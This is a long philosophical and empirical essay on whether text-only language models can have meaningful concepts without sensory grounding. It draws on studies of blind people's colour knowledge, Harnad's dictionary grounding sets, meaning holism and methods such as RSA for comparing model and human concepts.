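In the forthcoming paper *Does Thinking Require Sensory Grounding?*, Ayoob Shahmoradi, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that a pure thinker, one with no sensory system, is impossible. Shahmoradi's premise is that thinking requires mental representations, which are states that are about something. Inference can transform the content of these representations and pass it from one thought to another, but it cannot create content from nothing. Something else must produce the content through contact with whatever the thoughts are about, and Shahmoradi calls this a sensory system, in a broad sense. Without one, a thinker would have nothing to make inferences from.

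This is a serious challenge because Chalmers says he is not offering a theory of where content comes from. He relies on our finding it conceivable that a pure thinker has content.

A defender of conceptual roles will dispute the claim that inference only passes content on. Although a bank transfer only moves existing money, a metal disc becomes money because people exchange it, and a state may likewise come to mean "and" because of the transitions it takes part in. It is hard to say what contact with the subject matter of "and" would be. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection also applies here, because "and" joins thoughts that can be true or false, and a being with only logical concepts would have no such thoughts to join.

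The dispute therefore depends largely on whether calculation alone can make a state about the number two. If it can, a pure thinker has something to think about, and Shahmoradi's premise is false. Church encoding gives some support to the idea that it can, since it builds numbers in the lambda calculus out of functions alone, but it also shows that the same pattern can have more than one reading. Neither Chalmers's argument nor Shahmoradi's settles the question. Chalmers has shown that familiar theories do not rule out a pure thinker, but he needs to explain how its states get their content. Shahmoradi needs a reason why a state's role could never provide that content.

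It is less clear what the objection implies for language models, because they do have contact with something outside them, namely text. In an abstract for the *Boğaziçi University Philosophy Colloquium* (2026), Shahmoradi asks for a "generative mechanism" that plays the same functional role as the senses. Shahmoradi holds that no amount of skill at inference can replace this mechanism, but a model's training might conceivably be one. In a 2024 dissertation, Shahmoradi distinguishes dependent reference, which relies on an earlier success in referring, from independent reference, which does not, and argues that not all reference can be dependent. Yet all of a model's reference could be dependent, as long as some of the people whose words it learned from had referred independently.

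### What reading and writing add

Chalmers next supposes that a pure thinker can understand and produce language. It still cannot see, hear or touch, and it receives words in some digital form. He calls this a pure thinker/talker and considers it a closer parallel to a language model, though he does not claim that language models are thinker/talkers.

Language makes up for some of what the pure thinker lacked. A thinker/talker that received enough sentences about Obama's presidency and his birth in Hawaii could begin to think about Obama, because it can inherit the reference of his name from other speakers. It could learn science and history from what people told it. If someone said "That person is hungry", it could use "that person" to refer to the same individual, even though it could not pick anyone out by sight.

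Such a thinker could also work out things that nobody had told it. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, Chalmers imagines a large collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, including one that says City Hall is three stops downtown from 8th Street on certain lines. A system could infer how the stations are connected, because those connections best explain why the answers fit together, even though no amount of such text logically guarantees a single interpretation. Chalmers compares this to how our experience gives us reason to believe in an external world without proving that there is one.

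The subway is an easier case than colour, because a traveller mostly needs to know which stations are connected. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. She can say that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is closer to orange than to green, and how red light affects the eye, but she has never seen anything red.

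Jackson used Mary to argue that the physical facts leave something out. Chalmers uses her as an example of someone who has only part of a concept. Her use of "red" relies on other people who can recognise the colour, and on her knowledge of how red relates to other things. When she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she gains the rest of the concept. On his view, a thinker/talker would have about as much of the concept as Mary had in her room, though he suspects that the missing part would make little difference to how well it answered questions in text.

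Mary has advantages that a thinker/talker lacks. She knows what black, white and grey look like, so she can think of red as another thing of that kind. Mary is hypothetical, but there are real people who have been blind from birth, and they cannot do this.

### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might believe yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that many people still have the intuition that blind people can learn such facts but not understand colour more deeply.

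The evidence is against Locke. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that physical objects have colours, that thoughts do not, and that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red and orange are alike and that both differ from blue and green. In 2021 Armin Saysani and colleagues asked people to place colour words on scales such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and slow to fast, and blind people's answers resembled sighted people's. However, Trott notes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that blind people's judgements of which colours are similar vary more than sighted people's. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also thought red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people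 did.

Similar judgements can also come from different processes. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people compared colour words during a brain scan. In sighted people, activity in part of the visual cortex reflected how similar the colours were, while in blind people, activity in language-related regions did.

In another study from 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and others compared adults who had been blind from birth with sighted adults. They asked what colour various kinds of objects usually are, and how likely two objects of the same kind are to be the same colour. Sighted people agreed with one another more on the first question than blind people did. Trott reports that the groups did not differ on the second. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match more often than two pairs of trousers. They also gave similar reasons,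 citing growth or evolution for natural things and people's needs and intentions for manufactured ones. According to Emma Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, blind participants made similar inferences about new objects when they knew only the objects' category.

Some blind participants got an animal's colour wrong but still understood how its colour could be useful to it. Almost all the sighted participants said that white fur hides polar bears in the snow, while some blind participants said that polar bears were black so that they could absorb heat in the cold. (Polar bears do have black skin under their fur.)

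The reverse also happens. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* recounts a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the usual colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort the foods into groups. So a blind and a sighted person may both know that bananas are yellow, but the blind person may use that fact less in their thinking. By Harman's standard, this is a difference in conceptual role, which a quiz about the colours of fruit would not reveal.

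### What elephants and sharks look like

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. In the main task, people sorted 30 animals into piles, once each by shape, skin texture and colour. The table shows how closely the sortings matched, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column measures how easily sighted people could describe their piles, and is higher when they used fewer words and agreed on them.

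| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Individual sighted people and sighted group | Individual blind people and sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The difference between blind and sighted people was small enough to be due to chance for shape, but very large for colour. Sighted people sorted the animals into white, pink, black and grey piles, while blind people's piles showed no such pattern.

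This is odd if blind people learn what animals look like from descriptions, since colour was by far the easiest thing to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants' mistakes fit this. Asked whether hippos have skin, scales, feathers or fur, half of them chose fur, as one would for a typical mammal. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference can also be more accurate than looking. Some 55% of blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

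Another possible explanation for the result on colour is that people seldom mention the colour of a familiar animal, even though it would be easy to do so. Kim and colleagues considered this and knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) published a reply whose title states their conclusion, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, the gap may be due as much to what sighted people don't mention as to how blind people learn.

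The results for size and height were also mixed. The groups' average rankings were nearly identical, and 15 of 20 blind participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of 20 sighted participants. But only sighted people consistently judged bears bigger than cows. Individual blind participants' size rankings agreed with the online group's about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants in the laboratory.

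### Peeking, staring and sparkling

Blind and sighted people agree much more closely about verbs of seeing. In 2019, Bedny and colleagues asked adults from both groups how similar such verbs were in meaning. Kim and colleagues report that both groups distinguished staring, which is intense and prolonged, from peeking, which is brief, and a flash from a glow by how strong and steady the light is. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* calls the two groups' judgements "virtually indistinguishable". It adds that blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow", to abstract words such as "freedom", and to "rain", which blind people can feel and hear.

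Blind people may do better here than with animal colours because brightness and duration have close counterparts in other senses. A flash differs from a glow much as a bang differs from a hum. A blind person who has heard both sounds already understands sudden and steady, and only has to learn from language that light can be either.

### Why a blind person is a poor stand-in for a text-only model

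The studies show that people can learn a good deal about a sense they lack, but all the participants had touch, hearing and a body, whereas a text-only model has never heard a sound. The studies are good evidence against Locke, but they don't support the claim that a being with no senses could think.

Touch matters most for shape and size. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls such properties "remappable", because people who usually learn them by sight can also learn them another way. A blind person who has never touched a bear has probably touched a dog, so they can draw on what they know of size and fur when told that bears are large and furry. This fits a result in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, where blind people used gestures about as often as sighted people to represent objects that can be handled,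 but less often for animals and objects that can't be handled.

Helen Keller's life is even weaker evidence that language can be understood without senses. She could see and hear until an illness at nineteen months. Afterwards, as Chalmers points out, she still had touch, taste, smell and her bodily senses. Big Think describes how she recognised family members by the vibration of their footsteps. In the best-known episode of her autobiography, she feels water flowing over one hand while her teacher spells the word into the other, and realises that the word stands for the water. For critics such as Harnad, this is a strong example of a symbol acquiring its meaning through the senses. But it shows only how one person came to connect words with things, and there may be other ways. Much of what Keller later knew about sights and sounds must have come through language, but by then she already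 knew many things by touch.

Models have their own advantage in how much they read. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that GPT-4 correctly called aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, whereas in earlier research only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. A model can learn facts that a blind person rarely hears or has no reason to remember.

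Hauptman and colleagues also asked 19 adults who had been blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a 2023 text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects formed pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours was useful for one object and irrelevant or distracting for the other. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects for which colours were useful. On average, each blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of the sighted comparison group, compared with 0.72 for each sighted person's answers. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both groups.

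The groups diverged more on the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy-tale book had than the manual. GPT-4's differences matched blind people's fairly well (0.60), but their match with sighted people's (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. The match between blind and sighted people was 0.51. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 pairs, but they are what we would expect if GPT-4 and blind people both relied on language while sighted people also remembered real books and manuals.

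Blind participants explained their answers by what an object's maker would want, such as colours that hold a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar explanations, but it also justified an answer about instruction manuals by saying "Most I've seen". It had learned how sighted people explain such judgements, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it used anything like the blind participants' understanding of why things have colours, or drew on a vast memory of what people had written about them.

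## Whether a new sense creates meaning or enriches it

If someone blind from birth gained sight, few people would say that their word "lemon" had meant nothing until then. They had already held, peeled and tasted lemons, so seeing one would add to a concept they had. According to the enrichment claim, a text-only model that gains vision also adds to concepts it already has. The obvious difficulty with this comparison is that the model has never held or tasted anything.

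### The water analogy

Piantadosi and Hill support the enrichment claim with an analogy from chemistry. When people learned that water is H₂O, they connected "water" with "hydrogen" and "oxygen". This enriched the concept, but "water" already had meaning because it had a role in people's thinking. Piantadosi and Hill likewise see no reason to assume that the world of a system with a single sense is meaningless, even if more senses would clearly enrich it. They compare the octopus on the telegraph cable to someone who knows no chemistry. The octopus can't pick out a coconut by its appearance, and the person can't pick out water by its composition, but each has other parts of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill still suggest that acting and perceiving in surroundings like ours may give machines the richest understanding of language.

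The analogy shows that a concept can have meaning before its users learn something fundamental about it. But people could see water, drink it and wash in it before they learned chemistry, and a critic can say that this is why the word meant something to them. The order is also reversed, since chemistry added theory to a concept that people had acquired through their senses, whereas a camera adds something like perception to a concept that a model acquired from descriptions.

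The planet Neptune is a closer parallel. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin then found it with a telescope. Talk of the unknown planet clearly meant something before anyone had identified it. Yet these astronomers had seen other planets, so the critic can repeat the objection. Every human example is likely to have this flaw, because there has probably never been a thinking person who had never had any senses. The water analogy therefore illustrates the enrichment claim but doesn't show that it applies to text-only models. To show that, Piantadosi and Hill have to rely on their argument that conceptual roles give words meaning.

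Calling both touch and text "a single sense" also hides a difference between them. Someone with only touch could still handle lemons, while a text-only model receives only writing about them. On Chalmers's broad definition, text input counts as a sense because it brings in information from outside. A critic can accept that definition and still hold that touch alone would give a person a meaningful world but text alone would not.

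Piantadosi and Hill add that the discovery of H₂O led people to revise what "water" refers to. On Putnam's account, the word had referred to H₂O all along. If Putnam is right, the enrichment claim is easier to defend, because people were learning more about the same thing.

### How images enter a language model

In a common design, software first cuts a picture into small squares called patches. A 336 × 336 pixel picture gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches if each patch is 14 pixels wide. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, because each of its 196 pixels has a value for red, green and blue. An encoder, a neural network usually trained on pictures beforehand, then turns the patches into 576 new lists of numbers, each with information about one patch and its surroundings.

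The encoder's lists may not have the same length as the language model's word embeddings, and the language model has not learned to use them. A further component, the projection, converts them. In its simplest form it is one multiplication and one addition:

$$h_i = W v_i + b$$

Here $v_i$ is the encoder's list for patch $i$, and $h_i$ is a list of the same length as a word embedding. Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$. The software then puts the converted patches in front of the embeddings of the text, and the language model processes the whole sequence. It can have the same task as before, predicting the next token, but now with a picture to help:

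$$P(\text{token}_i \mid h_1, \ldots, h_{576}, \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

If a caption begins "A bowl of", the picture can make "lemons" much more probable than "soup". Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to achieve this. A converted patch only has to be a vector that the language model can use, so it need not match the embedding of any word.

Some developers train only the projection and leave the language model's weights alone. Such a model processes text without pictures exactly as it did before, so every relation among its words stays the same and the model has only gained another kind of input. Others use joint training, in which they also adjust the language model's weights on a mixture of text and pictures. "Lemon" may then relate differently to "lime" even in a conversation without pictures. Developers can also train one network on both kinds of data from the start, so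 it never has text-only concepts for pictures to enrich.

### Lemons and limes

A text-only model can learn a lot about how lemons differ from limes. The table lists some of the relations it can learn from text and what pictures could add.

| Aspect | Available from text | What a link to pictures adds or sharpens |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | lemons are yellow, limes green | which yellows and greens, and how they change as the fruit ripens |
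| Shape | lemons are oval with a pointed end, limes rounder | how pointed the end usually is, and how much single fruits vary |
| Size | limes are usually smaller | proportions beside a hand or a glass |
| Use | lemonade, lime in a margarita | what a slice or a wedge looks like |
| Taste | both are sour | nothing directly |
| Recognition | a description to match against other descriptions | the ability to name the fruit in an unlabelled picture |

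"Enrich" can mean at least three things. Pictures can give "lemon" more relations, such as a link to a certain pattern of light and shade on peel. They can also help the model make finer distinctions between things it already distinguished roughly. An unripe lemon is green and a fully ripe lime can be yellow, so a model that relied on colour words would confuse them, while one that had learned their shapes from pictures might not. Finally, pictures can provide a new way to pick out an actual lemon, at least when a camera is pointing at it.

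One kind of enrichment can occur without the others. A botany textbook connects a reader's concept of a lemon to many other concepts but may not help them recognise one. A supermarket scanner identifies bags of lemons by their barcodes but has almost no concept of a lemon. Bender and Koller care most about the ability to identify things, whereas Piantadosi and Hill treat recognising lemons as one more part of the concept's role.

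### Whether the old concept survives

Calling the change enrichment suggests that the model keeps its old concept and adds to it. But if a concept's role determines its meaning, adding anything to that role may produce a different concept. This worry comes from meaning holism, the view that changing the meaning of any word changes the meanings of all the rest (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Meaning Holism*, 2014). Theories based on inference tend towards holism because chains of inference connect every word to every other. For example, "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". On this view, if pictures changed what a model inferred about lemons, they would also change its concepts of fruit and yellow, and eventually replace all its concepts, including Australia.

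Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the reasoning:

1. An expression's meaning depends at least partly on its inferential relations.
2. There is no principled way to separate the inferences that fix its meaning from those that do not.
3. So all its inferential relations help to fix its meaning.

One strange consequence is that nobody could change their mind about whether dogs make good pets, because rejecting the sentence would change what they meant by "dogs" and "pets".

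Fodor and Lepore do not endorse this argument, which they call a slippery slope. Block (1998) makes the same criticism in *Holism*, pointing out that the lack of a principled line between having enough hair and being bald doesn't mean that everyone is bald.

Fodor and Lepore object that conceptual roles do not combine as meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and the way grammar joins them. But someone may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing this of cows or brown things in general. That belief affects what they infer from "brown cow", and it does not seem to come from the roles of the two words. Fodor and Lepore conclude that meanings cannot be roles. Block replies by counting "dangerous if brown" as part of the role of "cow". The roles then combine properly, but only because every such belief has become part of some word's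 role, which is holism again.

Holism, even if true, is a much weaker objection to the enrichment claim than it first appears. It applies to every discovery, so the chemists who found that water is H₂O would also have replaced all their concepts. And if vision replaces a model's concept of a lemon with a new one, the old concept still had a meaning of its own. Holism is therefore an objection to the word "enrich", but it doesn't support the claim that vision creates meaning where there was none.

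### Three ways to keep the concept

Many holists would answer as Block did about the tiger, that the old and new concepts are similar even if they are not the same. But it is hard to say what makes them similar. Pointing out that both support the inference from "lemon" to "sour" assumes that "sour" means the same before and after the new sense is added, which holism denies. Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar.

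Researchers who study neural networks can partly avoid this difficulty. They can identify words by their spelling and measure the distances between the internal states for "lemon", "lime" and "orange" before and after training on pictures. If the distances hardly change, researchers can conclude that the two arrangements are similar without assuming that any word kept its meaning. Whether similar arrangements amount to similar meanings remains a philosophical question.

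Lewis suggested a related reply, which Block describes. A state need not have the whole of a role, as long as it has most of it. If three inferences $A$, $B$ and $C$ are closely tied to a concept, having any two is enough:

$$(A \land B) \lor (A \land C) \lor (B \land C)$$

Suppose $A$ is the inference from "lemon" to "citrus fruit", $B$ is the inference from "lemon" to "sour juice", and $C$ is the move from a lemon's appearance to "lemon". A text-only model could have $A$ and $B$, and vision would add $C$ to a concept the model already had. But "lime" also leads to "citrus fruit" and "sour juice", so the model's state for "lime" would count as a concept of a lemon. Block warns that Lewis's proposal makes such confusions more likely. Listing many more inferences and requiring a larger share of them would make them less likely.

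Another solution is to divide each role into a core that fixes the meaning and a periphery that can change freely. For "bachelor", the core would include the inference to "unmarried", and the periphery would include the inference to "dislikes commitment". If a lemon's appearance is peripheral, vision enriches the concept of a lemon. If it is part of the core, a text-only model never fully had the concept, and vision completes it. The answer could differ between words, since appearance matters more to "red" than to "bachelor". However, many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is a principled way to find the core.

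According to the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, which part of a word's meaning matters depends on the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone offering sugar with coffee, where the sweetness of sugar matters and little else about it does. By this standard, a text-only model and a multimodal one might mean the same thing by "lemon" when suggesting a recipe but different things when helping someone sort fruit.

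The remaining solution relies on Block's division of meaning into an inner role and reference. If a text-only model's "lemon" already refers to lemons, perhaps because the model inherited the word from people, vision can change the word's role and give the model a richer concept of the same fruit. If the word did not refer to anything, vision might supply the reference, although much of the role was already there. Vision could therefore enrich one part of a word's meaning and create the other, so the two sides may not always be disagreeing about the same thing.

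Fodor and Lepore ask what ties a word's inner role to its reference, since nothing in the theory seems to prevent a word from having the inner role of "water" and referring to the number four. For inherited words, a history of use can explain the connection, because the speakers who passed on the word also wrote the sentences from which the model learned its role.

### How few words would need grounding

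According to Harnad, a text-only model has no meanings for a camera to enrich. His zebra example relied on two kinds of grounding, which he calls direct and indirect in *Language Writ Large* (2024). Direct grounding means learning by trial and error how to recognise a kind of thing and what to do with it, as a castaway alone on an island would have to learn which mushrooms were poisonous. Indirect grounding means learning from a description whose words the learner has already grounded. A text-only model can describe poisonous mushrooms to a person, as a textbook can, but Harnad argues that the model's own words have neither kind of grounding.

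Harnad and colleagues have used dictionaries to estimate how many words a learner would need to ground directly. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, drew an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. An invented dictionary of five words shows how this works:

- big: not small
- small: not big
- person: a human
- human: a person
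- giant: a big person

Someone who knows none of these words can't learn them from the definitions, because the definitions form circles, but knowing "big" and "person" is enough to work out the other three. "Giant" isn't used in any definition, so nobody needs to know it in advance. Removing every such word, and repeating this until no more can be removed, leaves what Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the kernel, which here has four words. A smallest grounding set needs one word from each circle, so it has two words, and there are four ways to choose them.

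Real dictionaries have far more circles, and the circles overlap. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed four dictionaries, using only the first meaning of each word and ignoring word order and grammatical words such as "if".

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
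| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

So a learner who knew between 1% and 2% of the words could in principle learn the rest from definitions. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are approximate because finding the smallest set is extremely hard, even for a computer. In an earlier analysis by the same group, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*, Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013) reported a larger proportion, with grounding sets about half the size of the kernel, or roughly 5% of the dictionary.

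Each grounding set combines fairly concrete words from the outer part of the kernel with words from its centre, which people tend to learn earlier but which are less concrete, so not every word in a set names something one could photograph. Harnad does not claim that a child who had grounded a thousand words could learn the rest from a dictionary. Lexicographers write for adults, and Harnad thinks people ground many more words directly than the minimum.

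These studies estimate how large a grounded base would have to be if words needed one, but they do not show that words do. A defender of conceptual roles can point out that the terms in Block's first physics course also formed a circle. The studies also treat each word as either known or unknown, so they do not account for a learner who has part of a concept.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad argues that grounding requires acting on things as well as sensing them, so he would not consider a camera enough. But according to *Vector Grounding?*, a language model that was also a robot "would have a shot at it" if it could learn to recognise and handle what the words in a minimal grounding set refer to.

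Suppose such a robot began with a fully trained language model and then grounded a thousand words. Tens of thousands of other words could then get indirect grounding through definitions the model had already learned. On Harnad's view, these words would acquire meaning even if the relations among them hadn't changed. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, those relations had already given the words some meaning, and the robot's experience would enrich it.

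### The same information in pictures or words

Whether vision adds meaning and whether it improves performance are separate questions. Chalmers asks whether sensing makes a system better at thinking, even on tasks that have nothing to do with the senses. It sometimes does in people, since picturing a mathematical problem can help them solve it. In 2023, Chalmers noted that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 had scored equally or very similarly on standardised tests such as law exams. He suggested that the multimodal version's small advantages might come from information in pictures that was missing from the text.

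Chalmers then imagines removing that advantage by converting all the multimodal model's pictures into text and training a text-only model on the result. If both models are powerful enough and have similar designs, he expects them to perform equally well on text tasks, because a powerful model could easily translate between the formats.

The argument is persuasive about what is possible in principle, but the conversion is harder than it sounds. A caption such as "two lemons in a blue bowl" is easy to learn from but leaves out most of the picture. Writing out every pixel of a 336-by-336 picture preserves everything but takes 338,688 numbers. A network processing them in sequence would have to learn which pixels were next to each other, whereas cutting the picture into patches keeps nearby pixels together. A multimodal model might therefore learn more from the same information with the same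 amount of computing. Chalmers's claim, however, is about models powerful enough for this difference in efficiency not to matter.

His argument also leads to a puzzle. Inside a computer, both a picture and its written version are sequences of ones and zeros. If a model processes them in similar ways, it is hard to see why only the picture should give it a sensory concept of red. Assuming that language models can have concepts at all, Chalmers lists three possible answers:

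1. Neither kind of model can have sensory concepts.
2. Text-only models can have them too, at least when they process suitable written versions of pictures.
3. Only multimodal models can have them, because pictures and text play different roles in those systems.

Chalmers tentatively prefers the second answer, since processing written versions of pictures well enough might count as a kind of sensing. The design with a separate encoder gives some support to the third, because pictures pass through a network that text never enters. But an engineer could remove the encoder and feed pictures and text into one network, and it seems unlikely that this change alone would deprive the model of the concept of red. It is more plausible that what matters is how the model uses the pictures, for example in judging which of two lemons is riper.

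### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly in what they expect when researchers add pictures to a model's training.

| View | A text-only model | The effect of adding pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment (Piantadosi and Hill) | already resembles people in many of its concepts | a gradual improvement, largest for concepts in which appearance matters |
| Grounded base (Harnad) | may perform very well, but its words have no meaning for it | better recognition of pictures, but no grounding without action |
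| Equal information (Chalmers) | does as well on text tasks as a multimodal model with the same information | little or no gain on text tasks once information is equal |

The enrichment claim would be hard to defend if text-only models' similarity judgements had almost nothing in common with people's, even for words such as "treaty" and "payment". It would also be hard to defend if adding pictures suddenly made all of a model's concepts much more human-like, including those with no typical appearance. A larger gain for "lemon" than for "treaty" would fit the claim well, but it would not refute Harnad, who can say that the pictures improved an ungrounded system.

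Grounding a minimal set of words in a robot would not easily decide between Harnad and his opponents either. If the robot could recognise horses and stripes, both sides would expect it to pick out a zebra from a definition, Harnad because the words in the definition were grounded, and Piantadosi and Hill because the robot had connected a new input to relations it already had.

Chalmers's prediction is easier to test. If a multimodal model does better on text tasks, researchers can give written descriptions of the same pictures to a text-only model of the same design and see whether the gap closes. A remaining gap would refute his prediction only if the descriptions contained all the relevant information and the text-only model was powerful enough to use it.

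## What text alone recovers of the perceived world

If the enrichment claim is right, a text-only model should resemble people in many of its concepts before anyone connects it to a camera. Researchers can't directly compare a person's concept of a lemon with a model's, because the person's is some state of a brain and the model's is a list of thousands of numbers. They instead compare the relations between concepts. For example, they test whether people and models both treat lemons as more like limes than like hammers, and repeat the test for hundreds or thousands of pairs.

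### How to compare two sets of concepts

The simplest way to measure how similar two things seem to people is to have them rate the pair, say from 0 for completely different to 6 for completely similar, and average the ratings. But people use such scales differently, so many experiments use odd-one-out triplets instead. A participant sees three items, such as a lemon, a lime and a hammer, and picks the one that least belongs. The third item changes what people pay attention to. A lime is clearly not the odd one out beside a lemon and a hammer, but it might be beside a lemon and a banana, because it is green. Random guesses match another person's choice a third of the time.

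Researchers can ask a model the same questions in words. They can also calculate how close its internal states for "lemon" and "lime" are. The two methods can give different results, because a model may contain a relation that has little effect on what it writes.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a table of distances for each system and measures how well the tables agree. Here is an example with four concepts and invented numbers.

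| Pair | People's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon and lime | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| lemon and banana | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| lime and banana | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| banana and hammer | 8 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 |
| lemon and hammer | 9 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| lime and hammer | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

The distances are on different scales, so a common method compares only their order. These imaginary people think a banana is more like a lemon than a lime, perhaps because lemons and bananas are both yellow. The model has it the other way round. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

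$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(1+1)}{6\,(36-1)} \approx 0.94$$

A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The 0.94 here is close to 1 mostly because of the hammer, which any system that can tell fruit from tools will put far from everything else. Without the hammer, three pairs are left and the correlation drops to 0.5. Scores therefore depend heavily on which items researchers choose, so it is risky to compare scores from different studies.

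People also disagree with one another, so a model cannot be expected to match them perfectly. To estimate a ceiling, researchers often split the participants into two groups and see how well one group's average answers predict the other's.

RSA compares only distances. A Procrustes fit tries to lay one whole arrangement on top of the other. (In Greek myth, Procrustes made his guests fit his bed.) Suppose each row of the matrix $X$ is the model's point for one concept, and the same row of $Y$ is the point that best represents people's judgements of it. After centring both arrangements and scaling them to the same size, one looks for the matrix $Q$ that brings them closest together:

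$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \; \lVert XQ - Y \rVert^2 = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \; \sum_i \lVert x_i Q - y_i \rVert^2$$

The condition $Q^{\top}Q = I$ means that $Q$ can turn or flip the arrangement but can't stretch or bend it. The procedure brings matching points as close together as possible, and the distance that remains between them is the misfit. Unlike RSA, the fit also allows predictions about single concepts. Researchers can find $Q$ from some of the words and then check whether it places the model's point for another word, such as "banana", near people's point for it.

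In both methods as described here, the researcher decides in advance which points correspond, usually by the spelling of the words. A good match therefore does not answer Putnam's relabelling argument, since the researcher has already supplied the labels.

A good match also leaves most of a concept's role untested. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show that "vixen" implies "mammal" but "mammal" doesn't imply "vixen". It also doesn't show how two things are alike. One system might put lemons near limes because of their taste, and another because the words appear in the same recipes. A poor match would count against the claim that a model's concepts have human-like roles, but a good match only shows one consequence of having such roles.

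### Colours and directions in early models

Colour was a natural place to start because scientists had already measured how different colours look to people. CIELAB is a system of colour coordinates designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how 18 one-word colour names are arranged in CIELAB and inside language models trained on text, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* Søgaard, one of the researchers, later defended the view that reference can come from likeness of structure.

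The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), and they also used a linear mapping to predict each word's place in colour space from the model's representation of it. A linear mapping can stretch the space as well as rotate it, unlike a Procrustes fit. Both methods gave a closer match than shuffled colour names did. The rank correlations were modest, and warm colours such as red and orange matched better than cool ones. So by 2021 researchers could recover a rough copy of part of the layout of human colour vision from models trained only on text.

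Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* whether a model could use such a layout. They compare the task to being lost in the woods. Once someone points you north, you know which way is south. If they mistakenly point east and call it north, you will think west is south, because you are relying on how the directions are related.

Their "woods" were small grids of zeros with a single 1 in them. For instance, a 1 near the top right corner stood for "northeast". For colours they used 367 names, each with an RGB code, three numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt gave the model some labelled examples, and the model then had to label a new grid or code. In the harder version, the right answer was a word missing from the examples. The prompt might give grids for north, east and northeast, and the model would have to name southwest.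 For colours, the prompt gave the six primary and secondary colours and 57 colours from one region, such as shades of red, and the model had to name colours outside that region.

A model could pass by remembering web pages that list colour codes. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also tested it in rotated worlds, where they turned the whole layout so that each name had a new place but the same relations to the other names. In random worlds, they shuffled the names, which destroyed those relations too. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right in the harder test.

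| Words to name | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions such as left and top | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |
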